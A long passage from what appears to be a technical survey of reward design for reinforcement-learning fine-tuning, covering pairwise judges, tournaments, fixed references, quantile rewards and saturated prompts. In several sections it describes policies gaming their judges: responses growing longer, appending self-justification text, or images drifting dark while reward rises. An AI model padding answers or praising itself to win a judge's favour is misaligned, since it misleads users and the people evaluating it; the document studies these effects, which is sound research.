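Take a judge that compares two equally good responses, and suppose that every extra 100 tokens adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the sigmoid turns them back into a probability.) A response of L tokens then beats one of L′ tokens with probability

P = σ(0.005 · (L − L′))

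A response wins 62 percent of the time if it is 100 tokens longer than its opponent, and 73 percent if it is 200 tokens longer. The chance of winning depends only on the difference in length. The table gives each response's chance of winning, averaged over its matchups with the other three in its group.

| Lengths in tokens | Shortest | Middle two | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 500 / 500 / 600 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
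| 4,900 / 5,000 / 5,000 / 5,100 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 4,000 / 5,000 / 5,000 / 6,000 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two rows match, so the pressure to write longer responses is as strong at 5,000 tokens as at 500. If the judge instead compared each sample with a stored 500-token response, a 5,000-token sample would already win almost every time and would gain almost nothing from another 100 tokens.

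The third row is more realistic, because lengths usually spread out as they grow. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so all three rows get the same advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. But the same shift in probability adds ten times as many tokens in the third row as in the first, so responses would grow by a steady percentage.

This pressure toward longer responses also exists without the comparison, since a reward model whose raw score rises by 0.5 per 100 tokens rewards each added token equally, however long the response already is. But with the comparison, the average win rate stays at one half while the responses grow, so it can't be used to detect the growth.

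A linear length penalty works poorly here because a response that is 100 tokens longer than the other samples gains about 0.12 in win rate, however long those samples are. A penalty below 0.12 per 100 tokens does not stop the growth at any length, and a larger one shortens responses until something else stops the decline. The earlier penalty of 0.2 · L/4,000 subtracts only 0.005 per 100 tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that subtracted a linear penalty because its judge preferred longer responses, but that judge compared each response with an anchor response, not with the rest of the group.

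This model is only an illustration, and it uses 0.5 for convenience. In practice, responses would stop growing longer at the token limit, or earlier if a KL penalty became large enough or the judge began to mark them down for padding.

### Do responses keep growing?

The most direct evidence comes from *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), in which Qwen3-8B judges its own samples. For each prompt, the model writes four responses and compares every pair four times, swapping the order in half of the comparisons to offset any preference for the first or second position. Each response's reward is its win rate. On news summaries, the average length passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations. Adding a rule to control length kept it at around 600.

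This confirms that judging within the group can lengthen responses quickly. It doesn't show that the growth would continue indefinitely, because the main results come from just 48 training steps. In the same paper, a rival method, Online-DPO, also had the model compare pairs of its own samples. Its summaries ended up 69 percent longer than the original model's, while SERL's were 12 percent longer.

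Under the length rule, a comparison counts only if the winner's length is within 20 percent of the loser's, and the winner then earns the loser's length divided by its own. A response that beats a 500-token one earns 0.91 if it has 550 tokens, 1.11 if it has 450, and nothing if it has 650.

In the formula, comparisons that don't count are still included in the denominator. If the other responses in a group have about 500 tokens, a 900-token or 300-token response therefore gets a reward of zero, however good it is. This keeps samples close to the group's current length, which slows drift toward longer or shorter responses but doesn't set a target length.

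In the model above, the smaller reward for longer winners would not fully offset the judge's preference for length. If two responses differ slightly in length, the shorter one gets a higher average reward only when both are below about 400 tokens. At 500 and 550 tokens, the longer one averages 0.51 and the shorter one 0.48. Since the summaries held steady at around 600 tokens, the real judge's preference for length was probably weaker than the model assumes, or depended on the ratio of the lengths rather than the difference.

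The model still improved with length controlled. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, its length-corrected win rate rose from 52.4 to 59.9 percent, while its answers became 3 percent shorter.

### A random opponent from the group

Comparing every pair takes many judge calls, since a group of 16 responses has 120 pairs. Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), the method Jia and colleagues use in *Writing-Zero*, instead picks one response at random as a temporary reference and compares the others with it. As *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out, the number of judge calls then grows in proportion to the group size rather than its square.

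The judge is a 32-billion-parameter language model. It writes criteria suited to the request, then a critique of both responses, then a score from 0 to 10 for each. Jia and colleagues used this judge to train Qwen3-32B-Base, a model trained only to predict text, and called the result Writing-Zero. For comparison, they trained the same base model with GRPO on the scores of an ordinary reward model. The table also includes their own model fine-tuned without reinforcement learning.

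| Model | Mean length | Mean length of self-justification | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's scores, GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned only | 1,251 | 125 | 3.31 | 8.56 |

The two trained models' responses differ in length by 580 units, of which 359 are self-justification, text appended to a response about how well it meets the request. The model trained on the reward model's scores also produced some gibberish. It still had the highest score in the table on WritingBench, a public benchmark, but the lowest on the in-house test. Jia and colleagues score the in-house test with a reward model they trained on human preferences, and they report that it agrees closely with human ratings.

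The two runs differ in both the judge and the method of comparison, so the improvement can't be credited to either one. The pairwise judge's accuracy doesn't explain it, because on two sets of human preferences about writing, that judge agreed with people less often (57.5 and 54.8 percent of the time) than the reward model did (64.7 and 62.8 percent). But the pairwise judge may still have a weaker preference for length and self-praise. Running BRPO on comparisons of the reward model's scores would have separated the effect of the judge from that of the comparison method.

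The gap was smaller when both runs started from the fine-tuned model, with in-house scores of 3.93 for BRPO and 3.69 for GRPO. Human raters preferred the BRPO model's response on 28 of 166 prompts and the GRPO model's on 18, and saw no difference on the other 120. Chance could easily produce a split of 28 to 18. Against the fine-tuned model itself, the BRPO model won 47 to 13, which is much stronger evidence that the training helped.

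Writing-Zero also shows that judging within the group need not make responses much longer, since its responses were only about 3 percent longer than the fine-tuned model's. The model above predicts this for a judge with little preference for length, but Jia and colleagues did not measure how often their judge prefers the longer of two equally good texts.

### Do the scores average zero?

Jia and colleagues say that BRPO's advantages have an expected value of zero and so need no normalisation. This would be true if every comparison had a winner and a loser, because the response and the reference come from the same policy and each is equally likely to win. But a response gets +1 only if it scores higher than the reference in every vote. Ties and split votes give it −1, like a defeat. If a fraction t of comparisons has no clear winner, the average score is

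(1 − t)/2 − (1 + t)/2 = −t

The reference also gets −1, since it cannot score higher than itself. With no ties, the average in a group of 16 is therefore −1/16.

With more than one vote, the average reward can be far below zero. Suppose the judge picks the better of two responses 60 percent of the time and votes twice, and a response scores +1 if it wins both votes and −1 otherwise. The better response wins both votes 36 percent of the time, the worse one wins both 16 percent of the time, and the votes split the other 48 percent of the time. The better response then averages −0.28 and the worse one −0.68.

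The offset acts like a baseline, so training still favours the better response, but the updates become noisier because most samples lose probability at each step. The rule also penalises split votes. A response that clearly wins half its comparisons and clearly loses the rest averages 0, while one that always splits the votes averages −1. Counting a tie as half a win would give both the same average.

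Jia and colleagues leave open whether split votes should score 0 instead, which would bring the average back to about zero. In their own test, a second vote raised the in-house score only from 3.84 to 3.86. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also draws a random reference from the group when training on stories, but gives the reference itself a score of 0.

### Lopsided groups and older references

Almost every response, including good ones, loses to a very strong reference and gets −1. BRPO therefore skips a prompt if the absolute value of the group's average score exceeds 0.6. With a group of 16, it keeps the prompt only if between 4 and 12 responses beat the reference.

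If the judge ranks the responses consistently, without ties, the filter keeps a prompt only when the reference places between fifth and thirteenth. A randomly drawn reference misses that range 7 times in 16, so the filter would drop 44 percent of prompts even though nothing was wrong with the responses or the judge. If the judge decided by coin toss, the filter would drop only 2 percent, so a low drop rate may be a sign of an unreliable judge. Subtracting the group's mean score would correct for a strong or weak reference and keep most of the prompts that the filter drops when the judge is consistent. For instance, if only one response beat the reference, it would get an advantage of 1.875 and the others −0.125.

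Jia and colleagues first considered using a good response from the previous iteration as the reference. They rejected this because the policy soon produces better responses than the old one, so new samples would be compared with a weak reference. They also note that finding the best response in a group requires a consistent ranking, which their pairwise judge does not provide without an additional reward model.

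The second reason is stronger than the first. A reference that the policy beats every time stops being useful, but one replaced at every iteration is only one iteration old. Jia and colleagues call the approach "problematic" without giving results for it. Scores against current samples cannot show progress, so Jia and colleagues had to measure it with the separate in-house reward model.

### Turning the same scores into comparisons

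The clearest way to isolate the effect of comparing samples is to keep the same judge and change only how its scores become rewards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pref-GRPO*, where they trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with eight images per prompt. In one run, the reward was the score from UnifiedReward, a model that rates one image at a time. In a second, they compared those scores pair by pair and used each image's win rate as the reward. In a third, a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, looked at two images together and picked the better one.

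In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on writing. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the scores of two existing reward models, then on the ranks of those scores within each group. The best response got 1, the worst 0, and the others evenly spaced values in between. They also trained a new model that reads several responses at once and ranks them.

| Benchmark and scoring model | Scores as reward | Same scores, compared within the group | New judge that sees the responses together |
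|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench (images), UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 64.32 | 69.46 |
| GenEval (images), UnifiedReward | 67.28 | 68.13 | 70.53 |
| WritingBench, Skywork | 72.88 | 73.64 | 81.33 |
| WritingBench, URM | 73.12 | 74.71 | 81.33 |

Comparing helped in all four rows, but by no more than 1.6 points. Changing the judge added between 2.4 and 7.7 points. The new judges see several responses together, but they were also trained differently from the old ones, so the last column doesn't show that seeing responses together caused the gain. Still, anyone with a fixed budget should probably look for a better judge before changing how the scores are combined.

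Wang and colleagues give more credit to the comparison, which they call the key stabilising factor, and cite the generated images as evidence. When the model was trained on UnifiedReward's scores, its images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while the reward kept rising. With another scoring model, HPSv2, colours became severely oversaturated after about 160 steps. Turning UnifiedReward's scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images.

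They attribute the drift to what they call an illusory advantage. Reward models that rate one image at a time give similar images nearly equal scores, and GRPO then inflates the small gaps when it divides by the standard deviation. HPSv2's scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and the run that used HPSv2 failed sooner, as this explanation predicts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found the same bunching in text, where scores given one at a time covered only about a quarter of the reward range within each group.

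Win rates do not fix the inflation of tiny gaps, because Wang and colleagues divide the win rates by their standard deviation too. When the win rates are computed from scores, a lead of 0.001 counts as a full win, so any eight images with different scores get the same eight advantages, evenly spaced from −1.53 to 1.53.

Converting scores to win rates does reduce the advantage an image gets from an extreme score. If one image scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage is 2.65 with raw scores and 1.53 with win rates. This may be why the conversion helped, since an image that exploits a flaw in the scoring model can easily be the outlier in its group. Training on the raw scores without dividing by the standard deviation would test Wang and colleagues' own explanation.

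The result is also relevant to the model of length growth. A scoring model that is biased towards dark images ranks the darkest image first whether the reward is its scores or its win rates, so training should still push towards darker images. If the cap on outliers only slows this drift, a longer run might still end up with dark images.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10 percent of the third run's verdicts at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random errors mostly average out over seven comparisons and many prompts, but a consistent preference for dark images or long answers would not. This test therefore provides little evidence about reward hacking.

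Ranking may speed up training. *GOPO* (2026) replaces a reward model's scores with ranks within the group. On summaries and chat, this method reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. Its text was not clearly better at that point, as GPT-5 preferred it to GRPO's only slightly more than half the time.

### Ranking correct answers

Niu and colleagues also use ranks where a program can check the answer. As training went on, fewer than 40 percent of groups contained both correct and incorrect answers, and the rest provided no training signal for GRPO. So they add a bonus of up to 0.1 based on each response's rank, and they always rank correct answers above wrong ones.

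Their ranking model tends to prefer long responses, so they first sort correct answers into length bands of 2,048 tokens, shortest first, and use the ranking model only to order answers within a band. Unlike a standardised length score, this rule stops favouring shorter answers once every correct answer has at most 2,048 tokens. After that, length affects the order only through the ranking model. Removing the rule lengthened responses from 6,013 to 6,317 tokens and changed average accuracy only from 47.1 to 47.2 percent.

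When every answer in a group is correct, the lower-ranked ones would still get negative advantages, as in the length schemes of the previous section. Niu and colleagues limit these negative advantages to −0.001. Their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 55.4 percent on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.4 percent under GRPO. On two sets of logic puzzles, it averaged 24.8 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for GRPO. Its responses were about 7 percent shorter than GRPO's.

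### Tournaments

A knockout tournament is another way to avoid comparing every pair. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, used one to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports with web search. For each question, the policy writes eight reports. The procedure is

- Shuffle the reports and pair them off.
- Let the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, pick the better report in each pair by criteria written for that question.
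- Give each winner a point and pair the winners off again, until one report is left.
- Repeat the whole tournament with new pairings, add up the points and rescale them so that the best report gets 1 and the worst 0.

One tournament among eight reports takes seven judge calls, while comparing every pair takes 28. The two methods also reward quality differently. The next table averages over many tournaments and assumes that the judge ranks the reports consistently.

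| Place | Share of all pairs won | GRPO advantage | Average tournament points | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.43 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.69 | −0.21 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −1.53 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

The tournament concentrates the reward on the best report, and training makes even the fourth-best of eight less likely. If the judge prefers longer reports, the tournament would therefore favour the longest one more strongly than win rates over all pairs would.

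The scores are from Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks, where the untrained model scored 32.1. The hours cover training up to step 600.

| Reward | Judge calls per question | Hours | Score at step 600 | Score at step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each report alone (average of five methods) | 8 | 11 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 89 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 60 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
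| 2 tournaments | 14 | 63 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 68 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

On average, comparing samples did better than scoring them. But GDPO, which normalises each criterion's score separately, reached 50.7 at step 1,100 without any comparison, as high as comparing all pairs did.

The evidence that tournaments beat all pairs is weaker. More tournaments should give a less noisy reward, but using three gave the best score at step 600 and the second worst of the six rows at step 1,100. Each setting had one training run, so differences of several points may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, including one in which the judge picks two winners out of four, and highlight the best result, 55.1. The average over all ten was 51.8 at step 1,100, only 1.2 points above all pairs.

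A single tournament needs fewer judge calls than scoring each report once, yet training took five times as long. The rounds have to run one after another, and the judge reads two long reports in each call. Longer reports would also slow training, but *Tournament-GRPO* gives no response lengths, so it is unclear whether tournaments made the reports longer. For images, Wang and colleagues found that comparing all pairs raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

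To check that the policy's gains were not specific to the judge used in training, Yang and colleagues had a different model grade the reports from step 600. Four settings with two winners out of four beat the all-pairs reward, scoring from 38.6 to 43.1 against 35.5. This is good evidence that the gains did not come from flaws peculiar to the training judge, but it is not evidence against a preference for length, which the two judges may share. On a benchmark of medical questions, the knockout tournaments in the table had almost no advantage. The setting with two tournaments scored 52.5, against 51.7 for all pairs, and the settings with one, three and four tournaments scored slightly below all pairs.

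*EnGRICH* (2026) continues the practice with a double-elimination tournament. A response drops out after its second loss, and its final place determines its reward.

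## Scoring against a fixed reference

A trainer can store one response per prompt before the run and have the judge compare every sample with it, instead of with other samples from the group. The signal fades as the policy becomes better than the stored response, and how quickly it fades depends on how the trainer turns the comparison into a reward.

### How the signal runs out

In the sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues, a response's reward is σ(gap), where the gap is its score minus the reference's. A small improvement in the score raises the reward by about σ(gap) · (1 − σ(gap)) per point, which is the slope of the sigmoid.

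| Gap | Reward | Slope | Reward gained from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0016 |

At a gap of 6, a small improvement raises the reward a hundredth as much as it does at a gap of 0. Some designers want this, because training then also stops rewarding responses that exploit the judge's mistakes. If a trainer stores rewards in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the signal disappears completely above a gap of about 6.2, because every reward there rounds to exactly 1.

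With win-or-lose scoring, a group stops providing a training signal once every response in it beats the reference, because all the rewards are then 1 and every advantage is zero. The table gives the share of groups in which this happens, assuming that each response wins independently with the same probability.

| Win rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
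| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

These figures are too optimistic if the win rate varies between prompts. When the policy always wins on half the prompts and wins 80 percent of the time on the other half, its average win rate is 90 percent, but 58 percent of groups of eight are all wins. If the loss contains a KL penalty, the update for such a group comes only from that penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the anchor.

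The groups that still contain a loss are also less informative than before. Suppose the judge prefers a response to the reference with a probability equal to the sigmoid of the response's lead in points. A response level with the reference then wins 50 percent of the time, and one that is a point ahead wins 73 percent. With about 8 comparisons of each, the difference between their win rates equals its standard error. If the responses are instead 4 and 5 points ahead, they win 98.2 and 99.3 percent of the time, and reaching the same ratio takes about 190 comparisons of each.

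The same applies in reverse when the reference is far too good. At a win rate of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups of eight responses lose every comparison. A response six points behind the reference gains as little from improving as one six points ahead.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes most of the sigmoid's flattening. Four responses with gaps of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 get rewards between 0.50 and 0.65, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.35, −0.44, 0.46 and 1.33. If all four gaps are six points larger, the rewards differ by at most 0.0011, but the advantages are still −1.43, −0.35, 0.53 and 1.25. A GRPO run can therefore keep learning from a sigmoid reward long after the sigmoid has flattened.

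It also keeps learning from the judge's errors. Four equally good responses whose scores differ only by chance get advantages as large as four that really differ in quality. Without the division, the sigmoid would shrink both these errors and the real differences almost to nothing.

The noise is worse when it enters after the sigmoid. Suppose a response's reward is the share of eight votes in which the judge prefers it to the reference. For the four responses with gaps from 6 to 6.6, all 32 votes are wins in 94 percent of groups. In most of the other groups, there is one losing vote, and the response that gets it has an advantage of −1.73 while the other three have 0.58. The losing vote goes to the worst of the four 33 percent of the time and to the best 18 percent, so the full-sized update is mostly noise.

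*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the general case for recommender models. When reward differences within a group are about as large as the noise, group-normalised advantages stay at full size but their sign is random. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch shrinks them in proportion to the group's own spread. This protects a run in which only some prompts have saturated. If all of them have, the batch's standard deviation is also tiny, and the noisy advantages return to full size.

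Not dividing at all is safer when the rewards are graded. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found in one test that removing the division made the training reward rise faster and reach a higher peak, although a higher training reward does not always mean a better model.

### The ceiling in a quantile reward

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) introduced QRPO, which scores each response against stored responses to the same prompt. Before training, QRPO samples between 1 and 20 responses to each prompt from the starting model and stores their reward-model scores. A response's reward is the share of these scores that are no higher than its own. With ten stored scores, a response that matches or beats eight of them gets a reward of 0.8.

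The quantile solves a mathematical problem. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy satisfies

π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = exp(R/β) / Z

where R is the reward of response y, π_ref is the starting model, and Z is the average of exp(R/β) over that model's own responses. For ordinary scores, a few rare high values dominate this average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating it for normally distributed scores with β at 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. But the quantiles of a model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scores look like. Z is then β · (exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, and QRPO can train the policy by simple regression towards the ratio in the formula, using stored responses from any source.

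With β at 0.1, a response with a reward of 1 should become ten times as likely as under the starting model. A reward of 0.77 leaves the probability unchanged, and a reward of 0.5 cuts it to about a fifteenth of its starting value. Rewards are capped at 1, so a response that just beats the best stored one and a response that is far better should both become ten times as likely.

The share of responses that reach the ceiling depends on β and on the number of stored scores. A fresh sample from the starting model beats all ten stored responses about 9 percent of the time. If training reached its optimum with β at 0.1, the policy's responses would beat all ten about half the time. With a single stored response and β at 0.003, which is closer to the settings that produced the paper's best results, more than 99 percent of the policy's responses would beat the stored one.

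Most of these experiments score a fixed set of training responses, not new samples from the policy, so the quality of that set limits how much the policy can improve. On the Magpie-Air dataset, whose responses come from a stronger model than the one being trained, QRPO did nearly as well with one or three stored scores as with more. When the training responses came from the starting model, extra stored scores kept improving the result. Matrenok and colleagues explain that the stronger model's responses score higher than almost anything the starting model writes, so extra samples from the starting model hardly refine their quantiles. Using fewer samples saves computation, but the reward barely ranks the stronger model's responses against each other.

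This coarse reward still worked well. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO on Magpie-Air reached a length-corrected win rate of 50.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, against 47.7 percent with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On a second dataset, the figures were 49.8 and 39.4 percent. For a Mistral model, the gap was 2.3 points on the first dataset and zero on the second.

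Policies trained with QRPO also showed little preference for longer responses, while those trained with DPO showed a clear one. Both methods used the same reward model, which its developers had trained to counteract a preference for length. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that DPO loses this correction because it uses only which response in a pair scored higher. QRPO's quantiles also discard information about the size of score differences, but less of it.

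They acknowledge that once a model improves drastically on the reference, "the quantiles become less informative", and they suggest training in rounds, with the latest policy as the new reference each time. They also show that N rounds with a KL weight of β have the same optimum as one round with β/N. That proof assumes the reward stays the same in every round. Recalculating the quantiles from the new reference's samples changes the reward, so the equivalence no longer holds exactly. Recalculating is still worthwhile because it spreads the rewards for the policy's own responses evenly between 0 and 1 again.

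*Apertus* (2025) trained its open models with QRPO, using ten stored responses per prompt. QRPO did about as well as DPO at 8 billion parameters and better at 70 billion. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a successor that uses DPO for this step, first on stored responses and then on fresh samples from the current model.

### How good should the reference be?

A fixed reference can supply a useful signal for a whole training stage. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that went through two stages of general reinforcement learning. The first used GRPO with scores from a reward model. The second used a binary reward based on whether a pairwise judge preferred the model's response to a reference answer. The judge was trained on pairs of responses, one from a strong model and one from a weak model, and was penalized if swapping their order did not reverse its verdict.

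| Benchmark | Fine-tuned model | After the scoring stage | After the comparison stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard V2 (chat) | 60.2 | 66.6 | 73.8 |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 44.4 | 47.7 | 55.1 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (programming) | 62.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

The comparison stage improved chat more than the scoring stage had and left programming about the same. But it also used a new judge trained on new preference data, so the gains may not come from comparing with a reference.

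In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the reference. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3.1-8B, already fine-tuned for writing, to write long texts. The prompts came from the training sets of LongWriter and WritingBench. For each prompt, they collected one response each from the starting policy, Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and a grading model scored all five. They kept the 1,500 prompts from each set on which the policy scored furthest below the best of the other four.

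During training, Qwen-Plus compared each new response with a reference and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It agreed with human judges 75 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for Claude 3.7, but it was far cheaper, and judging a whole run cost only about $54. The policy's response always came second in the judge's prompt. Judges tend to favour the first response, so this order deliberately put the policy at a disadvantage, and it avoided the cost of judging each pair in both orders. The runs used PPO for about 400 steps, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per response.

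To test the effect of reference quality, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the WritingBench prompts with references that never changed.

| Reference | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The starting policy's own response | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available response to each prompt | 82.51 |

The pairwise reward did better than asking a language model to rate each response alone, which reached 84.50.

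Lei and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that weak references, such as the policy's own early responses, make the reward saturate quickly and stop progress. The run with self-generated references gained 3.09 points and finished 0.18 behind the best run, which is less than the best run's standard deviation of 0.23 over repeated evaluations. If its reward did saturate early, the run had already made nearly all the gains that stronger references produced.

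Their claim therefore rests on the general argument that a policy stops learning when it wins every comparison, and on indirect evidence from changing references during training. The win rate over the course of the self-generated run would test the claim directly. If it was close to 100 percent well before step 400, the reward saturated, and the final score shows that this did little harm. If it was still at 80 percent by step 400, the run was too short for saturation to matter. The policy's disadvantage as the second response may have delayed saturation by keeping the win rate lower for longer.

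The evidence against very strong references is better. With the best available references, the model ended up 1.2 points worse than before training. Lei and colleagues attribute this to wins being so rare early on that training became unstable, which fits the arithmetic for groups that lose every comparison. But the repeated evaluations measure only the noise in testing a finished model, not how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

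### Replacing a beaten reference

One way to address saturation is to replace each reference once the policy beats it. For every prompt, Lei and colleagues sort the five stored responses from lowest to highest grade. Training starts with the lowest, which is usually about as good as what the policy already writes. They switch to the next reference when the policy's response wins, and keep the current one after a tie or a loss. The references therefore change at a different rate for each prompt, and the schedule needs no extra samples or judge calls.

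They compared this with two alternatives for the same Qwen model. One mixed references of all levels throughout, and the other split the data in advance into an easier and a harder part.

| Schedule | WritingBench | Creative writing | Average over three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 | 70.24 | 82.17 ± 0.10 |
| Mixed references | 86.51 | 71.47 | 83.41 ± 0.23 |
| Two parts, set in advance | 86.40 | 72.84 | 83.83 ± 0.54 |
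| Next reference after each win | 87.23 | 73.19 | 84.49 ± 0.37 |

Most of the improvement comes from training at all. Replacing beaten references raises the average by 1.1 points over mixing them and by 0.7 over the two-part schedule, but the 0.7 is about the size of the noise in that difference. On WritingBench, the full schedule scores only 0.25 higher than the earlier run in which Qwen-Plus supplied every reference, even though the scheduled run also trained on the LongWriter prompts. That comparison is also slightly biased towards the schedule, because the model that scores WritingBench also sorted the references. The schedule probably helps, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence against starting with the best reference.

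The other results suggest that the method as a whole is robust. It raised the average from 84.04 to 87.29 for the Llama model and from 85.99 to 88.53 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Using GRPO instead of PPO, or DeepSeek-V3 instead of Qwen-Plus as the judge, changed the 7-billion-parameter model's average by less than 0.2.

A weakness of the schedule is that it replaces a reference after a single win and never restores the old one. A policy with a 20 percent chance of beating a reference has a 59 percent chance of doing so at least once in four attempts. An unreliable judge makes this worse. If it wrongly gave a worse response the win a quarter of the time, 68 percent of prompts would move up within four attempts without any improvement in the policy. A prompt that moves up too early is stuck with a reference that the policy may almost never beat, and references like that did harm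 in the test of fixed references.

The short runs limited the damage. At 32 responses per step, 400 steps provide 12,800 responses, or about four for each of the 3,000 prompts. A prompt could reach its fifth reference only by winning nearly every time. In a run ten times as long, many more prompts would reach the top of the list through lucky wins.

A trainer that already samples responses in groups can require stronger evidence before replacing the reference, without sampling more responses. If at least six of eight responses must beat the reference, a policy with a true win rate of 20 percent will replace it in about one in 800 groups, while a policy with a true win rate of 80 percent will do so in 80 percent of groups. If a single win were enough, the weaker policy would replace the reference in 83 percent of groups. Restoring the previous reference after a long run of losses would also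 help.

Changing references also makes the reward curve harder to interpret. The win rate falls each time a stronger reference comes in, so the curve may stay flat while the policy steadily improves. To track progress, one can log how far each prompt has moved up its list and periodically compare the policy with the original references.

### When every response wins

A schedule doesn't help once the policy has beaten the last reference in the list. Tasks with right-or-wrong answers have the same problem, because no answer scores higher than a correct one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, studied what to do with prompts the model already answers correctly. They trained only on 4,300 problems from the MATH dataset that the starting model solved in all eight attempts, and tried changes to the prompts, sampling, reward and advantage.

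The most successful change was to add wrong answers deliberately. The trainer asks the current policy for incorrect solutions and replaces two ordinary responses in the group with them. In a group with six correct and two wrong responses, GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

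| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| GRPO with a higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| GRPO with a reward model's score added | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| GRPO with three imaginary zero rewards | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| GRPO with the final answer changed in correct solutions | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| GRPO with wrong solutions written by the policy | 31.53 | 41.22 |

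Plain GRPO gained 3 points on the larger model even though every prompt looked saturated. A policy that sometimes fails can still answer a problem correctly eight times out of eight. If its true success rate is 95 percent, it will get all eight right about two times in three, and about a third of its later groups of eight will contain an error. A prompt that looks saturated is therefore worth sampling again before discarding it.

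The quality of the wrong answers matters. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution restores the same spread of rewards, but it made both models worse than plain GRPO did. This is unsurprising, since training then makes a chain of correct steps less likely because the last line is wrong.

The gain for Qwen3-4B was uneven across benchmarks. Nearly half of it came from GPQA Diamond, where plain GRPO lowered the score from 38.9 to 31.3 percent, while adding constructed errors brought it to 40.4. On AIME 2025, the model with constructed errors scored 25.5 percent, slightly below plain GRPO's 27.4. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rose only from 24.97 to 25.63.

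Yang and colleagues also tested training sets in which only some of the prompts were saturated, adding wrong solutions to those and leaving the rest alone. The average improved by 1.8 to 3.1 points, including when only 40 percent of the data was saturated. In another run, they periodically searched the remaining data for prompts the policy had newly mastered and recycled those as well. By step 80 they had found 443, and accuracy on AIME 2025 had risen from 22.1 to 32.7 percent. They present this as a preliminary demonstration, but it at least shows that the set of saturated prompts has to be updated as the policy improves.

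When a response is rewarded for beating a reference, adding constructed failures would solve only part of the problem. A deliberately bad essay would lose to the reference, so the rewards in the group would vary again. But all the ordinary responses would still win and get the same advantage, so training would steer the policy away from bad essays without favouring the best of the good ones. Ranking the winners takes a stronger reference or a finer score. The reward model's score in the table is one such finer score, and it was the next-best change for the larger model.

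### Imaginary samples

Another way to make the advantages non-zero is to add an imaginary response with the maximum reward when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation, as Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *NGRPO*. This helps when every response in a group fails. With eight wrong answers and one imaginary correct one, the mean reward is 0.11 and each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.35 instead of zero. If every response already has the maximum reward, the advantages stay at zero because the rewards are still all equal.

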